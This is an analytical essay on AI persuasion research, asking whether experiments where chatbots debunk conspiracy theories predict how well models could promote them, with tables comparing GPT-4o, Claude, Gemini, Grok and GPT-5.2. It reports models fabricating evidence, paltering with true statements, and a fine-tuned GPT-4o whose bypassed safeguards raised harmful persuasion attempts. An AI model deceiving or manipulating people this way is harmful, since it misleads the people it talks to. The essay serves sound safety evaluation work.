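Other researchers avoid promoting false conclusions by choosing questions that have no agreed answer. An AI can argue for or against higher taxes, for example, without defending a position that the evidence contradicts. Like studies that persuade only toward accurate or consensus views, these studies exclude outright falsehoods, but they let the AI argue in either political direction.

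The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments in the United Kingdom with 19 language models and 42,357 people. Some people took part more than once, giving 76,977 participations in total. The Oxford Internet Institute's ethics committee, a research board at the UK AI Security Institute and the MIT committee approved the work.

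The first set of conversations covered ten positions from YouGov polls. The researchers chose positions with moderate public support, so that opinions could shift, and balanced liberal and conservative positions. They later used 697 positions, partly from YouGov topics and partly from GPT-4o, which wrote two liberal and two conservative positions for each of 90 subtopics. They then removed any that seemed unclear, irrelevant or inappropriate. Participants rated their agreement with the assigned position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

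On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers had expected several factors, including a model's size and its knowledge of the participant, to make it more persuasive. Size helped modestly, and a tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

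Instructions and later training made a larger difference. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later training for the newer one. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

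Many of those claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a subset. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

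This pattern could arise because false claims are themselves persuasive, or because a model that makes more claims becomes more persuasive and also makes more mistakes. The researchers tested this by telling one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. This made it no more persuasive than the ordinary information prompt did. Its estimated effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the study's conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

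This supports the second explanation, but the test was weak. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The two groups of participants therefore heard almost equally accurate arguments, and comparing them can't show what would happen if a model invented most of its evidence. The study was also about policy opinions, where a persuader can usually find some true facts for either side. Someone arguing for a baseless conspiracy theory has fewer true facts to use and may depend more on invented ones.

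The study also shows that participants can encounter false claims even when the issue is contested. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made an average of 22.5 factual claims, of which about 30% were inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation. A board that approves such a study because neither side of the issue is false should still ask how researchers will correct the inaccurate claims.

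Opinions on contested issues also returned further toward their starting point than conspiracy beliefs did. In one study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of GPT-4o conversations remained after a month. This doesn't establish that persuasion toward true beliefs lasts longer than persuasion toward false ones, because the studies differed in their participants, topics, models and measures.

### What one-directional results leave unknown

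A debunking experiment with a control group estimates a well-defined quantity:

debunking effect = average rating after debunking − average rating after an unrelated conversation, among people who held the belief at the start.

A negative number means that debunking worked. The difference is the effect of the whole debunking conversation. It is harder to attribute it to the accurate evidence alone, because each conversation also contained courtesy, encouragement and whatever authority the participant gave to an AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand think that facts produced most of the effect, and their analysis of the transcripts supports this, but they acknowledge that the experiments did not isolate the cause.

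The result also comes from a particular model and prompt. Wardle and colleagues noticed that the debunking AI often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counseling method based on open questions and reflective listening, although nobody had told it to. They recommend repeating such studies with different prompts and models to see whether the effect holds. This would make the estimate of how well AI persuades people toward true beliefs more reliable, but it would not let researchers estimate persuasion toward false ones.

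Among other things, these studies don't measure whether a model will mislead people when asked. Suppose two models each lower believers' ratings by 15 points, but one refuses every request to promote a conspiracy theory and the other always complies. They would get the same score in a debunking experiment, even though only the second would be useful to a propagandist. Researchers can test whether a model complies without recruiting participants, but that doesn't show how people would respond to what it writes.

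That response may depend on whether the evidence is invented. In the 2024 experiments, the model argued for the truth and almost always drew on real documents and measurements, but a model arguing for a falsehood can make up its evidence. This could make it more persuasive, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest, or less persuasive if people notice that something is wrong. A study in which nearly all of the model's claims are true can't show which of these happens.

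Debunking experiments also leave out the people whom a misinformation campaign would most want to reach. The 2024 analysis excluded people who named no conspiracy theory or rated theirs below 50, so everyone in it was undecided about their theory or leaned toward it. The results therefore don't show how someone who has never taken chemtrails seriously would react to a good case for them. That person may find the theory too implausible to consider, or may be easier to persuade because they have never heard the arguments for it. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

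Even believers' reasons for resisting a debunking AI may not apply to an AI that argues for their beliefs. Wardle and colleagues quote one participant who was reluctant to accept official government sources as proof. Other participants accused the chatbot of being naive or of believing whatever it had read. A chatbot that claimed the government was hiding something would not have to overcome that distrust, and might benefit from it.

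### Whether the literature recommends restricted designs

Some studies test persuasion in only one direction because their research question calls for it, not as a compromise with an ethics board. Costello, Pennycook and Rand wanted to know whether evidence could change the minds of conspiracy believers, so debunking was the obvious thing to test. They call the relative strength of AI persuasion for true and false content a key open question.

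Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether an AI can persuade people toward either side of the same claim, to find out whether truth has an advantage. If it can, its persuasive power does not depend on the claim being true, and researchers can learn this even when they cannot be sure which side is right. Jones and Bergen do not recommend one-directional designs as a response to ethics review. They call research into more persuasive AI "potentially ethically fraught" because it could speed up the development of dangerous systems, and they advise care over what researchers publish.

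## What it means to assume that persuasion is symmetric

A researcher who uses a debunking experiment to estimate how well the same model could mislead people has to assume that persuasion is symmetric. Under this assumption, a model that moved people X points toward the truth could move them about X points away from it. In the first of the 2024 experiments, debunking lowered belief by 16.8 points, so the same model could have raised belief by about 16.8 points if told to. The assumption exaggerates the danger if persuasion toward falsehoods is weaker than persuasion toward the truth, and understates the danger if it is stronger.

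Researchers could work with unequal effects if the ratio between them was constant. If persuasion toward falsehoods always had 70% of the effect of persuasion toward truths, they could measure the effect toward truths and multiply by 0.7, without exposing anyone to a falsehood. But if the ratio varied between models, topics or listeners, they would have to test persuasion toward falsehoods each time to measure it.

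### Five kinds of symmetry

The claim that persuasion is symmetric can mean at least five things:

- Average change: the model moves people equally far in both directions, on average.
- Spread: individual changes vary around the average in the same way.
- Durability: the changes last equally long.
- Behavior: the changes affect what people do to the same extent.
- Willingness: the model argues for the false side as often as for the true side when told to.

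When researchers assume that persuasion is symmetric, they usually mean that the average change is the same in either direction, but studies measure change differently. Some record points on a belief scale, while others, such as *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), look at whether persuaders steer people toward correct or incorrect answers.

Equal averages can hide very different effects on individuals. In this invented example, ten people start at 50 on the 0–100 belief scale. Five talk with a debunking model and five with a bunking model.

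| Group | Ratings afterward | Aligned changes | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking | 50, 50, 50, 40, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 50 | 12 |
| Bunking | 60, 61, 62, 63, 64 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12 |

Debunking made one person abandon the theory and left three unchanged, while bunking made everyone slightly more inclined to believe it. Which effect matters more depends on how belief leads to action. Bunking has produced five new spreaders if people repeat a theory to friends once their rating reaches 60, but none if they repeat it only at 90. Costello and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in their conspiracy experiments.

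Durability is hard to compare because researchers can leave a true belief alone for two months, as they did after the 2024 debunking conversations, but have to correct a false one within minutes. Behavior can also differ from belief. Jones and Bergen note that changing a rating requires almost nothing of participants, whereas acting on a belief may require time or money. The consequences of acting may also depend on the direction of persuasion, since someone who publicly endorses a conspiracy theory risks looking foolish in a way that someone who publicly doubts it usually does not.

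### When the model does not try

A model can also fail to persuade people of a falsehood because it never argued for it. The attempt rate is the share of conversations in which the model actually argues for the side it was assigned. It enters the measured result like this:

observed effect = attempt rate × effect when the model tries + (1 − attempt rate) × effect when it does not.

Suppose a model always complies when told to debunk a theory, and lowers belief by 12 points. When told to argue for the theory, it tries in only 20% of conversations, and raises belief by 15 points in those. In the other 80%, it explains why the theory is wrong, which lowers belief by 5 points. The observed bunking effect is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × (−5) = −1 points.

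That result makes the model look harmless, but when it complies, it is better at promoting the theory than at debunking it, and anyone who removed its safeguards might get the full 15 points. Assuming symmetry would have led to an estimate of 12 points, which is much too high for the model as released and somewhat too low for the model without safeguards. The released model's figure is the relevant one for concerns about ordinary users with simple prompts, and the 15-point figure is relevant for concerns about propagandists who can disable refusals.

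In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured models' attempts to persuade without using human volunteers. They told models to persuade a simulated person, played by another model, of claims on 600 topics, and a third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. In the first round, every model tried on essentially all the benign topics, but models differed widely in how often they tried on seriously harmful ones. A model's willingness to argue for harmless claims therefore doesn't predict its willingness to argue for harmful ones.

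A model's refusals of other harmful requests are not a reliable guide to whether it will attempt harmful persuasion. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of 100 seriously harmful topics, although it refused every time they asked it directly for help with the same acts. After they fine-tuned it to bypass its safeguards, the rate at which it attempted persuasion on topics involving mass murder rose from 48% to 93%.

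The researchers scored attempts as yes or no because the judging model could not reliably grade effort. When they told GPT-4o to persuade at a set intensity, the judge identified the level correctly 86% of the time on the coarsest scale but only 2% of the time on a 100-level scale. A halfhearted argument therefore counts the same as a determined one. If a model argues weakly for falsehoods, its "effect when it tries" will understate what it could do with full effort.

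A model may also start arguing and then give up. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had language models argue for assigned answers to science and reasoning questions. The models conceded in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend the right one. Only about a fifth of the concessions came in the model's first message, so checking only the first reply would miss most of them.

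Jones and colleagues warn that dropping these conversations and calculating the effect from the rest could make the model look more persuasive than it is. The model may have conceded because the participant understood the question well and argued tenaciously, so dropping the conversation would remove someone who was unusually hard to mislead. Costello and colleagues reduce a related problem by assessing whether the model would have complied with the opposite instruction. They can then compare bunking conversations in which the model tried with debunking conversations in which it would have been willing to bunk. This accounts for refusals at the outset but not for later concessions. Using a model with its safeguards removed avoids most exclusions, but removing them could also change how well the model argues.

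### Why truth might have the advantage

Mercier (2017) argues in *How Gullible Are We?* that people are less gullible than philosophers and social scientists have often supposed. If people readily accepted harmful messages, others would exploit them, so he expects humans to have evolved defenses against this. He argues that listeners compare a message with what they already believe, adjust their trust to the speaker's competence and good will, and evaluate the arguments, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. If it works, someone arguing for a true claim should usually be more persuasive than someone arguing for a false one, because the true claim has better evidence and listeners respond to it.

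Jones and Bergen add that a true account is consistent with itself and with what people observe, while a false one may force its defender to hide contradictions. For example, Jones and colleagues asked participants when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days was half its final size. The answer is day 9, and models told to defend day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations.

The main weakness of this argument is that listeners compare a claim with their own beliefs, not with the facts. As *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* explains, the more a message conflicts with what people already believe, the more likely they are to reject it. Someone with mistaken beliefs will therefore tend to reject true claims that contradict them. Jones and Bergen suggest that young-earth creationism may remain popular partly because it seems more intuitive than evolution. Good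 arguments can overcome this resistance, but that means people will accept the truth only if someone argues for it well enough.

Vigilance also seems to depend on suspicion. In an experiment reported in *Beware of vested interests*, people judged whether conclusions followed logically from a survey. They spotted invalid conclusions better when the source was a corrupt politician than when it was a respected member of the community. People may treat a chatbot more like the respected community member. When participants in the last experiment by Jones and colleagues first disagreed with an AI adviser, before they had any evidence of its reliability, it persuaded them 83% of the time.

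Defenders of Mercier can reply that trust could not survive in society if people were easy to exploit. *In Trust We Trust* makes this argument. It accepts that people are much worse at detecting deception than they think, but adds that they become more vigilant when more is at stake. But trust between people also survives because most people are trustworthy and liars risk their reputations. A chatbot instructed to lie has no reputation to lose in the conversation, so vigilance that works well enough between people may not work as well against it.

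### Why neither side might have the advantage

Costello and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that AI persuasion is "truth-blind" from the listener's side. They think a chatbot persuades mainly by presenting many relevant claims that look like facts. Listeners can't check a dozen such claims in a conversation that typically lasts five to ten minutes, so invented evidence may work as well as real evidence.

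However, a listener does not have to check facts to notice that an argument makes no sense. Jones and colleagues found some evidence of this when they pooled their experiments. Among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, models were only about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed when arguing for the truth. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points. This advantage appeared in conversations but not when participants saw only a hint naming an answer, which suggests that discussion helped expose bad arguments.

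This objection is strongest for puzzles that listeners can work out for themselves. They can't tell by reasoning alone whether a quoted government document exists, so the view that persuasion works equally well for true and false claims is more plausible for conspiracy theories than for questions about sourdough.

Jones and colleagues also note that the correct answer was always the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. The models may have argued better for answers they already favored. If so, truth's advantage could disappear when a developer trains a model to favor a falsehood. It may also shrink as models improve. Jones and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues, who found that truth had a smaller advantage when the persuaders were more skilled.

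### Why falsehood might have the advantage

Hannah Arendt argued in her essay "Lying in Politics" that lies are often more plausible than reality, because the liar knows in advance what the audience wants or expects to hear. Reality, she wrote, has "the disconcerting habit of confronting us with the unexpected" (*Arendt on the Political Lie*, Harper's, 2009). Jones and Bergen extend this idea to what they call supernormal arguments. Sugary foods satisfy an appetite that evolved for other foods, but don't provide the same benefits. Similarly, they suggest, a system that searched through enough arguments might find some that feel more convincing than the truth ever could.

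Costello and colleagues suggest that their participants may have found the case for a conspiracy theory more informative because it violated their expectations. This is hard to reconcile with Arendt's argument that lies succeed by meeting expectations. A skilled liar could do both by offering surprising details that confirm an existing suspicion, but surprise alone may hold people's attention without changing their minds. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* explains why it can make sense to favor one's own beliefs over someone else's conflicting claim, since other people have different interests.

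A persuader arguing for a true conclusion can lie too, so a debunker willing to invent evidence has all the liar's techniques as well as the real evidence. In most of the conspiracy experiments, the researchers let the model fabricate in both directions, which is the right comparison for testing whether the direction itself matters. Outside the laboratory, a health agency that must be honest may face a propagandist who can lie, and the propagandist could win even if listeners were equally open to true and false conclusions.

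Arendt herself saw a limit to the liar's advantage. In another passage from the essay, quoted on the site WIST (2011), she argues that effective lying depends on a clear notion of the truth the liar wants to hide. The liar has to keep track of what really happened to steer people away from it, a burden an honest speaker does not have. But she also allows that truth may not prevail in public, so listeners may not discover the lie.

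### Why comparing believers with skeptics does not test symmetry

Debunking a theory with people who firmly believe it and arguing for it ("bunking") with people who firmly reject it is not a reliable test of symmetry, because one group may be more persuadable than the other. Suppose debunking lowers belief from 80 to 65 among believers, while bunking raises it from 20 to 25 among skeptics. The threefold difference could reflect an advantage for truth, but it would also appear if these believers moved 15 points in response to any argument and these skeptics only 5.

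Starting both groups 30 points from the middle does not solve this, because the groups may still differ in their reasons for their beliefs and their attitudes to the chatbot. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction. If believers in a theory trusted AI more than skeptics did, that difference alone could look like a truth advantage.

The same problem can arise when the groups contain similar people. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, chance decided whether the final question was one that the participant had answered correctly or incorrectly. The adviser always disagreed, so it argued for the truth only to people who had been wrong and for a falsehood only to people who had been right. Someone who is confident and right may understand the subject, while someone who is confident and wrong may be relying on a hunch that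 a short explanation can dispel. The truth advantage could reflect what people knew beforehand as well as the quality of the arguments. This may not matter for predicting what happens in ordinary life, where people often do have better reasons for their true beliefs, but it does matter for the claim that listeners can recognize a true argument.

Costello and colleagues avoided these problems by randomly assigning unsure people to the two sides. But if the pattern Jones and colleagues found for reasoning questions also holds for conspiracy theories, a truth advantage would be hardest to detect among unsure people. Equal effects on them would not show that a model could mislead a confident skeptic as easily as it could correct a confident believer.

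## Conspiracy experiments that argue in both directions

Costello and colleagues measured bunking and debunking with the same procedure and the same kind of participant, so their experiments allow a simple test of the symmetry assumption. A researcher can use the debunking results alone to predict how far each model would raise belief in a conspiracy theory, then compare those predictions with the bunking results.

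The January 2026 version of the paper had a different title and three experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It concluded that the model persuaded equally well in both directions unless the researchers told it to be truthful. The revised version adds a fourth experiment with newer models from four companies, slightly changes some of the earlier figures, and makes the much weaker claim that truth had no consistent advantage. That claim would hold if one model were better at promoting conspiracy theories and another were better at debunking them, but a debunking test still couldn't show how dangerous either model is.

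### Participants and models

Randomly assigning unsure participants keeps differences between believers and skeptics from affecting the comparison. To check that participants were unsure, the researchers used a language model as well as the 25–75 cutoff on the slider. The model first read each participant's description of the theory and their reasons for believing and doubting it, and rejected descriptions that showed firm belief or disbelief. Participants could try again once. The model accepted borderline cases, including subjects only loosely related to conspiracy theories, such as sightings of mysterious animals.

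This procedure excludes firm believers and skeptics, as well as people who can't name a theory they are unsure about. This last group may include many people with little interest in conspiracy theories. The first three experiments required a desktop or laptop computer. Their participants were 82–88% white, with average ages between 47 and 59, so the results are weak evidence of how a teenager with a phone would respond.

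The experiments differed mainly in the model and its instructions:

- Study 1 used a variant of GPT-4o that refuses less.
- Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o.
- Study 3 used the standard GPT-4o with an instruction to make only accurate arguments, whichever side it took.
- Study 4 used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with their usual safeguards.

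### Predicting bunking from debunking

The table uses each debunking effect as the predicted bunking effect. Both effects are changes in points in the direction the AI argued, and a positive error means the prediction was too high.

| Experiment and model | Debunking effect (predicted bunking effect) | Measured bunking effect | Error | Bunking as a share of debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, GPT-4o variant that refuses less | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 | 112% |
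| Study 2, standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 | 92% |
| Study 3, GPT-4o with accurate arguments only | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 | 41% |
| Study 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 | 136% |
| Study 4, Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 | 64% |
| Study 4, Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 | 113% |

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for conspiracy theories, belief in them fell by 14.0 points, so even the assumed direction of the effect was wrong for this model.

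The predictions for Studies 1 and 2 are very good, with errors of 1.0 and 1.5 points. In the January version, each average in Study 3 had a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference between two such averages had a margin of about 3. If the other GPT-4o experiments had similar margins, chance could easily explain the errors in Studies 1 and 2. Anyone who had seen only those two experiments could reasonably have accepted the symmetry assumption.

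In Study 4, Claude Opus 4.6 was better at bunking than debunking, while Gemini 3 Pro was better at debunking. Of the three models in the table, Gemini 3 Pro was the most persuasive at debunking, followed by Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the order was reversed for bunking. Three models would reverse order by chance one time in six, so this doesn't prove that good debunkers make poor bunkers. But it gives a regulator no reason to expect that a debunking test would identify the model that could do the most harm.

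The six errors in the table average only about +1 point because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, which makes the assumption look more accurate than it is. The typical error, ignoring sign, is 4.4 points. The cancellation doesn't help someone who wants to know about a particular model.

Researchers also could not correct the predictions with a constant ratio, because the ratio ranges from 41% to 136%. Even without Study 3, where the accuracy instruction limited bunking, it ranges from 64% to 136%.

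The ratio also seems to depend on the listener. Participants began by answering a 15-item questionnaire about conspiracies in general. In the January version's exploratory analyses, debunking was weaker relative to bunking among participants with higher scores in all three experiments. The symmetry assumption is therefore most likely to understate the danger for people who already lean toward conspiracy theories. Political ideology made a difference only in Study 1.

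### Whether drift could explain the differences

Without a control group, drift could account for some of the difference between bunking and debunking. A drift of 4.6 points toward doubt would produce Gemini 3 Pro's entire 9.2-point gap.

But similar drift should have affected participants who talked with Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting for it would widen Claude's gap in favor of bunking from 6.1 points to 15.3. Correcting for drift therefore can't make both models equally persuasive in each direction, unless the two models had very different participants. The lack of a control group leaves some doubt about which direction each model argued more persuasively, but it can't easily explain why the models differed.

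Chance is another possible explanation, since Study 4 divided its participants among four models and its averages may be less precise than those in Study 3. But even if each average had a margin of error of 5 points, the margin for the difference between Claude's gap and Gemini's would be about 10 points, which is smaller than the actual difference of 15.3.

New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two debunking trials with 1,514 American adults who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants talked with a debunking chatbot, some read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information, and a control group talked with an AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions. A two-way experiment could use all three groups. Researchers could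 easily measure drift in beliefs with the control group, and the fact sheet would help show how much a conversation adds beyond the information itself.

The close match in Studies 1 and 2 may not hold for recent events. David Rand, one of the researchers, told New Atlas that a model debunking classic conspiracy theories can draw on a lot of existing material. Participants in the bunking experiments commonly chose subjects that people have argued about for years, such as the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. Within days of an event, a debunking model has few established facts to use, but a bunking model that is allowed to lie can still invent evidence. Bunking might then have a larger advantage than it did in these experiments, though this would need testing.

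### When the model does not argue for the theory

GPT-4o's weaker bunking in Study 3 has two sources, which the attempt-rate formula can separate. An automated judge found that the model argued for the theory in 85.2% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In the other 14.8%, belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. If *x* is the effect when the model tried, then:

4.55 = 0.852 × *x* + 0.148 × (−14.4)

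This gives *x* ≈ 7.8 points. The debunking effect was 11.0 points, about 6.4 points larger than the overall bunking effect. About half of this gap comes from conversations in which the model did not try to persuade, and the other half from weaker persuasion when it did.

The researchers' own comparison, limited to theories that the model would have argued either for or against, gave a similar result. In the January version, bunking was 3.2 points weaker than debunking (95% interval 0.2 to 6.1). Debunking therefore seems to have had some advantage when the model could use only accurate arguments, but that advantage could be very small.

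The researchers also read 60 conversations in which the judge had found no attempt to promote the theory. The model had often begun by advocating the theory, then argued against it as it introduced accurate information, so these participants in effect received a debunking. The 14.4-point fall in belief exceeds the 11.0 points from deliberate debunking, but its interval, from 7.8 to 21.0, is wide enough that chance could explain the difference. Selection may also have contributed, because the model may have stopped advocating most often when a theory had the least supporting evidence, and such theories could also be the easiest to debunk.

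GPT-5.2's results in Study 4 look similar. It almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A bare refusal would probably have left ratings almost unchanged, so the model seems to have explained why the theories were wrong. That is good for its users, but the result doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 could promote a theory if someone got around its safeguards.

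The January version reports that, among conversations in which the model tried to argue for the conspiracy theory, the effect with the accuracy instruction was 67% lower than in Study 2 and 58% lower than in Study 1. These percentages don't match the averages. The 7.8-point effect is 66% of the effect in Study 2 and 57% of the effect in Study 1, so the published percentages probably describe how much of the effect remained. If so, the instruction reduced the effect of genuine attempts by roughly 35–40%. The reduction reaches about two-thirds only if it includes conversations in which the model argued against the theory.

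### Correcting the prediction for refusals

Researchers can measure attempts with simulated users, so they could adjust a debunking result for refusals without misleading anyone. Suppose that GPT-4o in Study 3 moved belief by 11.0 points toward a theory when it argued for it, and by 11.0 points away from it otherwise. With an attempt rate of 85.2%, the predicted bunking effect is:

0.852 × 11.0 + 0.148 × (−11.0) ≈ 7.7 points

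The measured effect was 4.6, so this adjustment cuts the error from 6.4 points to about 3. It also correctly predicts that GPT-5.2, which hardly ever argues for conspiracy theories, would lower belief in them.

Adjusting for refusals can't correct the prediction for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already 6.1 points too low. An attempt rate can't exceed 100%, so the adjustment can only reduce the predicted effect of bunking. The remaining errors are therefore the more dangerous kind, in which a safe experiment underestimates a model's ability to mislead people.

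Refusals probably don't explain all of Gemini 3 Pro's weaker bunking. If it raised belief by the full 25.3 points when it tried and lowered belief by 14.4 points when it didn't, the measured 16.1 points would mean that it tried only about 77% of the time. But other tests suggest that it rarely declines to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. It was apparently more willing than the other companies' models, yet it had the smallest effect of the three models in Study 4 that raised belief.

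In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. GPT-5.2 also refused to promote conspiracy theories, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in them more than any other model. Companies may reasonably treat recruitment to a terrorist group as more dangerous than a theory about the Kennedy assassination, but the contrast shows that an attempt rate measured on one kind of harmful subject can't be assumed to hold for another.

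The measurement of attempts is also imperfect. Kowal and colleagues, who developed the judge in 2025, compared its labels with those of three researchers and found 84% agreement. Agreement ranged from 100% on harmless opinions to 77% on seriously harmful topics. The comparison included no conspiracy theories and left out outright refusals, which are easy to recognize. The 85.2% attempt rate in Study 3 could therefore be several points too high or too low. The judge also assessed only the model's opening argument, so if the model sometimes reversed its position later, the 7.8-point estimate could understate the effect of sustained persuasion.

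### Misleading people with accurate statements

Costello and colleagues attribute the effect that remained under the accuracy instruction to paltering, the active use of truthful statements to mislead. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which passively leaves out relevant information.

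A chatbot arguing for chemtrails could deceive in any of these ways. It lies by commission if it invents a leaked government memo. It lies by omission if it leaves a mistaken belief about aircraft exhaust uncorrected after a participant mentions it. It palters if it brings up the CIA's MK Ultra experiments to suggest that the government is probably spraying chemicals too, because the experiments were real but are not evidence about what is in aircraft trails.

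The accuracy instruction did make the model's claims more accurate. The researchers used one language model to extract factual claims from the conversations and another, connected to a search engine, to rate each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). The January version reports these average ratings:

| Experiment | Bunking | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 70 | 79 |
| Study 2 | 77 | 89 |
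| Study 3 | 90 | 91 |

The same model made more accurate claims when told to, so its false claims in Study 2 were not simply the result of ignorance. In Study 3, the model argued for opposite conclusions, at least one of which must usually have been wrong, yet the automated fact-checker rated both sets of claims as about equally accurate. It checked each claim separately, so it could not detect a misleading conclusion built from true statements. Any safeguard that only looks for individual false claims has the same limitation.

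The checker can also be wrong about individual claims, especially when reliable sources are scarce or disagree. An average conversation contained around 40 claims, so checking them all by hand would have been impractical. Small differences in these ratings deserve little weight, but the rise in bunking accuracy from 77 to 90 is large enough to suggest a real change.

Accurate claims could be persuasive even when the researchers permitted lying. The January version divides each experiment's bunking conversations into quarters by average accuracy. In the most accurate quarter, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The Study 1 increase was almost as large as the average for all bunking conversations in that study.

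This comparison can't establish that invented evidence adds almost nothing, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to more or less accurate conversations. Some theories have more suggestive facts in their favor than others, and may therefore be easier to promote. A model asked to defend a theory with little real support may depend more on invention, and might accomplish little without it.

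The reason the accuracy instruction weakened bunking is also unclear. Removing invented evidence may have left the model with weaker arguments. The instruction may also have made the model add caveats, present both sides, or argue with less conviction. A yes-or-no judgment of whether the model tried to persuade can't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison with Studies 1 and 2 is also between separate experiments rather than between randomly assigned groups within one experiment. The researchers did not preregister Study 3 separately, so they published no plan for it before collecting its data. Researchers who choose their analyses after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, favor the ones that give a striking answer. Still, debunking worked about equally well in all three experiments, which makes it less likely that Study 3 had more stubborn participants. The difference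 between bunking and debunking within Study 3 does come from comparing randomly assigned groups.

If an ethics board required an accuracy instruction to make a bunking experiment safer, it would also change what the experiment measures. The 4.6-point effect in Study 3 is a reasonable estimate of what GPT-4o did under that instruction, but it poorly estimates what the model could do for someone who wanted it to lie. The standard model raised belief by 11.9 points when it was able to lie.

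### How participants judged the AI

Participants often thought more highly of the bunking AI. In Study 1, those who heard the case for a theory rated the arguments as stronger and the AI as more collaborative than did those who heard the case against it. The results were similar in Study 2, but some of the differences were smaller in Study 3. However, the two groups gave similar ratings of how biased the AI was.

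These judgments are a poor guide to persuasion. In Study 2, participants rated the bunking AI as more persuasive, although bunking moved belief slightly less than debunking did. In Study 3, participants still rated the bunking AI as slightly more informative and collaborative, although its effect was less than half the size of debunking's. A researcher who asked people only how convincing they found each argument, instead of measuring their beliefs, could therefore be wrong about which side had more influence.

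Participants had chosen a theory they found at least somewhat plausible, which may partly explain the ratings. A chatbot that develops the theory may seem more pleasant and cooperative than one that objects to it, without being more convincing. This preference could still matter if companies train their models to earn high ratings from users, because that training might reward a model for encouraging such theories.

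### Large changes of mind

Bunking and debunking also differed in how often they produced large changes in belief, which averages don't show. Costello and colleagues found that 16% of participants in the debunking condition moved 40 points or more in the direction the model argued, compared with 7% in the bunking condition. Debunking was therefore more likely to make an unsure person reject a theory than bunking was to make one embrace it. A debunking experiment would thus overestimate how many committed believers a model could create, even when it predicted the average effect well.

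The starting ratings could account for part of the difference. Only people who began at 40 or above could fall by 40 points, and only people who began at 60 or below could rise by 40. If more participants started above 60 than below 40, more had room for a large fall than a large rise. People may also find it easier to rule out a theory than to become certain of it, because one good counterexample can disprove a claim about a secret plot, while showing that the claim is plausible doesn't prove it.

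Even the smaller figure is a concern for an ethics board. If 7% of participants in a bunking condition move 40 points or more toward a conspiracy theory, a study with 500 people in that condition would shift about 35 of them that far. A plan based only on the average effect would overlook the participants who most need a successful correction.

### Mock social media posts

The two directions differed most clearly in Study 4, where participants wrote mock social media posts. Debunking had a large beneficial effect on the posts, while bunking had little effect. Both produced large changes in belief, so the models often made people more inclined to believe a theory without making them much more inclined to promote it.

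Several explanations are plausible. Endorsing a theory publicly can make someone look foolish, whereas debunking gives people facts they can repeat without that risk. Debunking also produced more large changes of mind, and people who have become sure of something may have more to say about it. The experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Mock posts also don't show exactly what people would do online, because nobody reads them and they bring no likes, arguments or embarrassment. Real audiences could make people even more reluctant to endorse a conspiracy theory, but a sympathetic group could encourage them. A small average effect could also hide a few people who become enthusiastic promoters, and a propagandist may need only those few.

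Despite these uncertainties, the result helps an ethics board judge the risk that participants will spread a false claim before the researchers correct it. On this evidence, most people who become somewhat more convinced by a chatbot are unlikely to publicize the theory right away. A debunking study would have misled the board on this point, because its large effect on posts would have suggested that bunking would change what people shared just as much.

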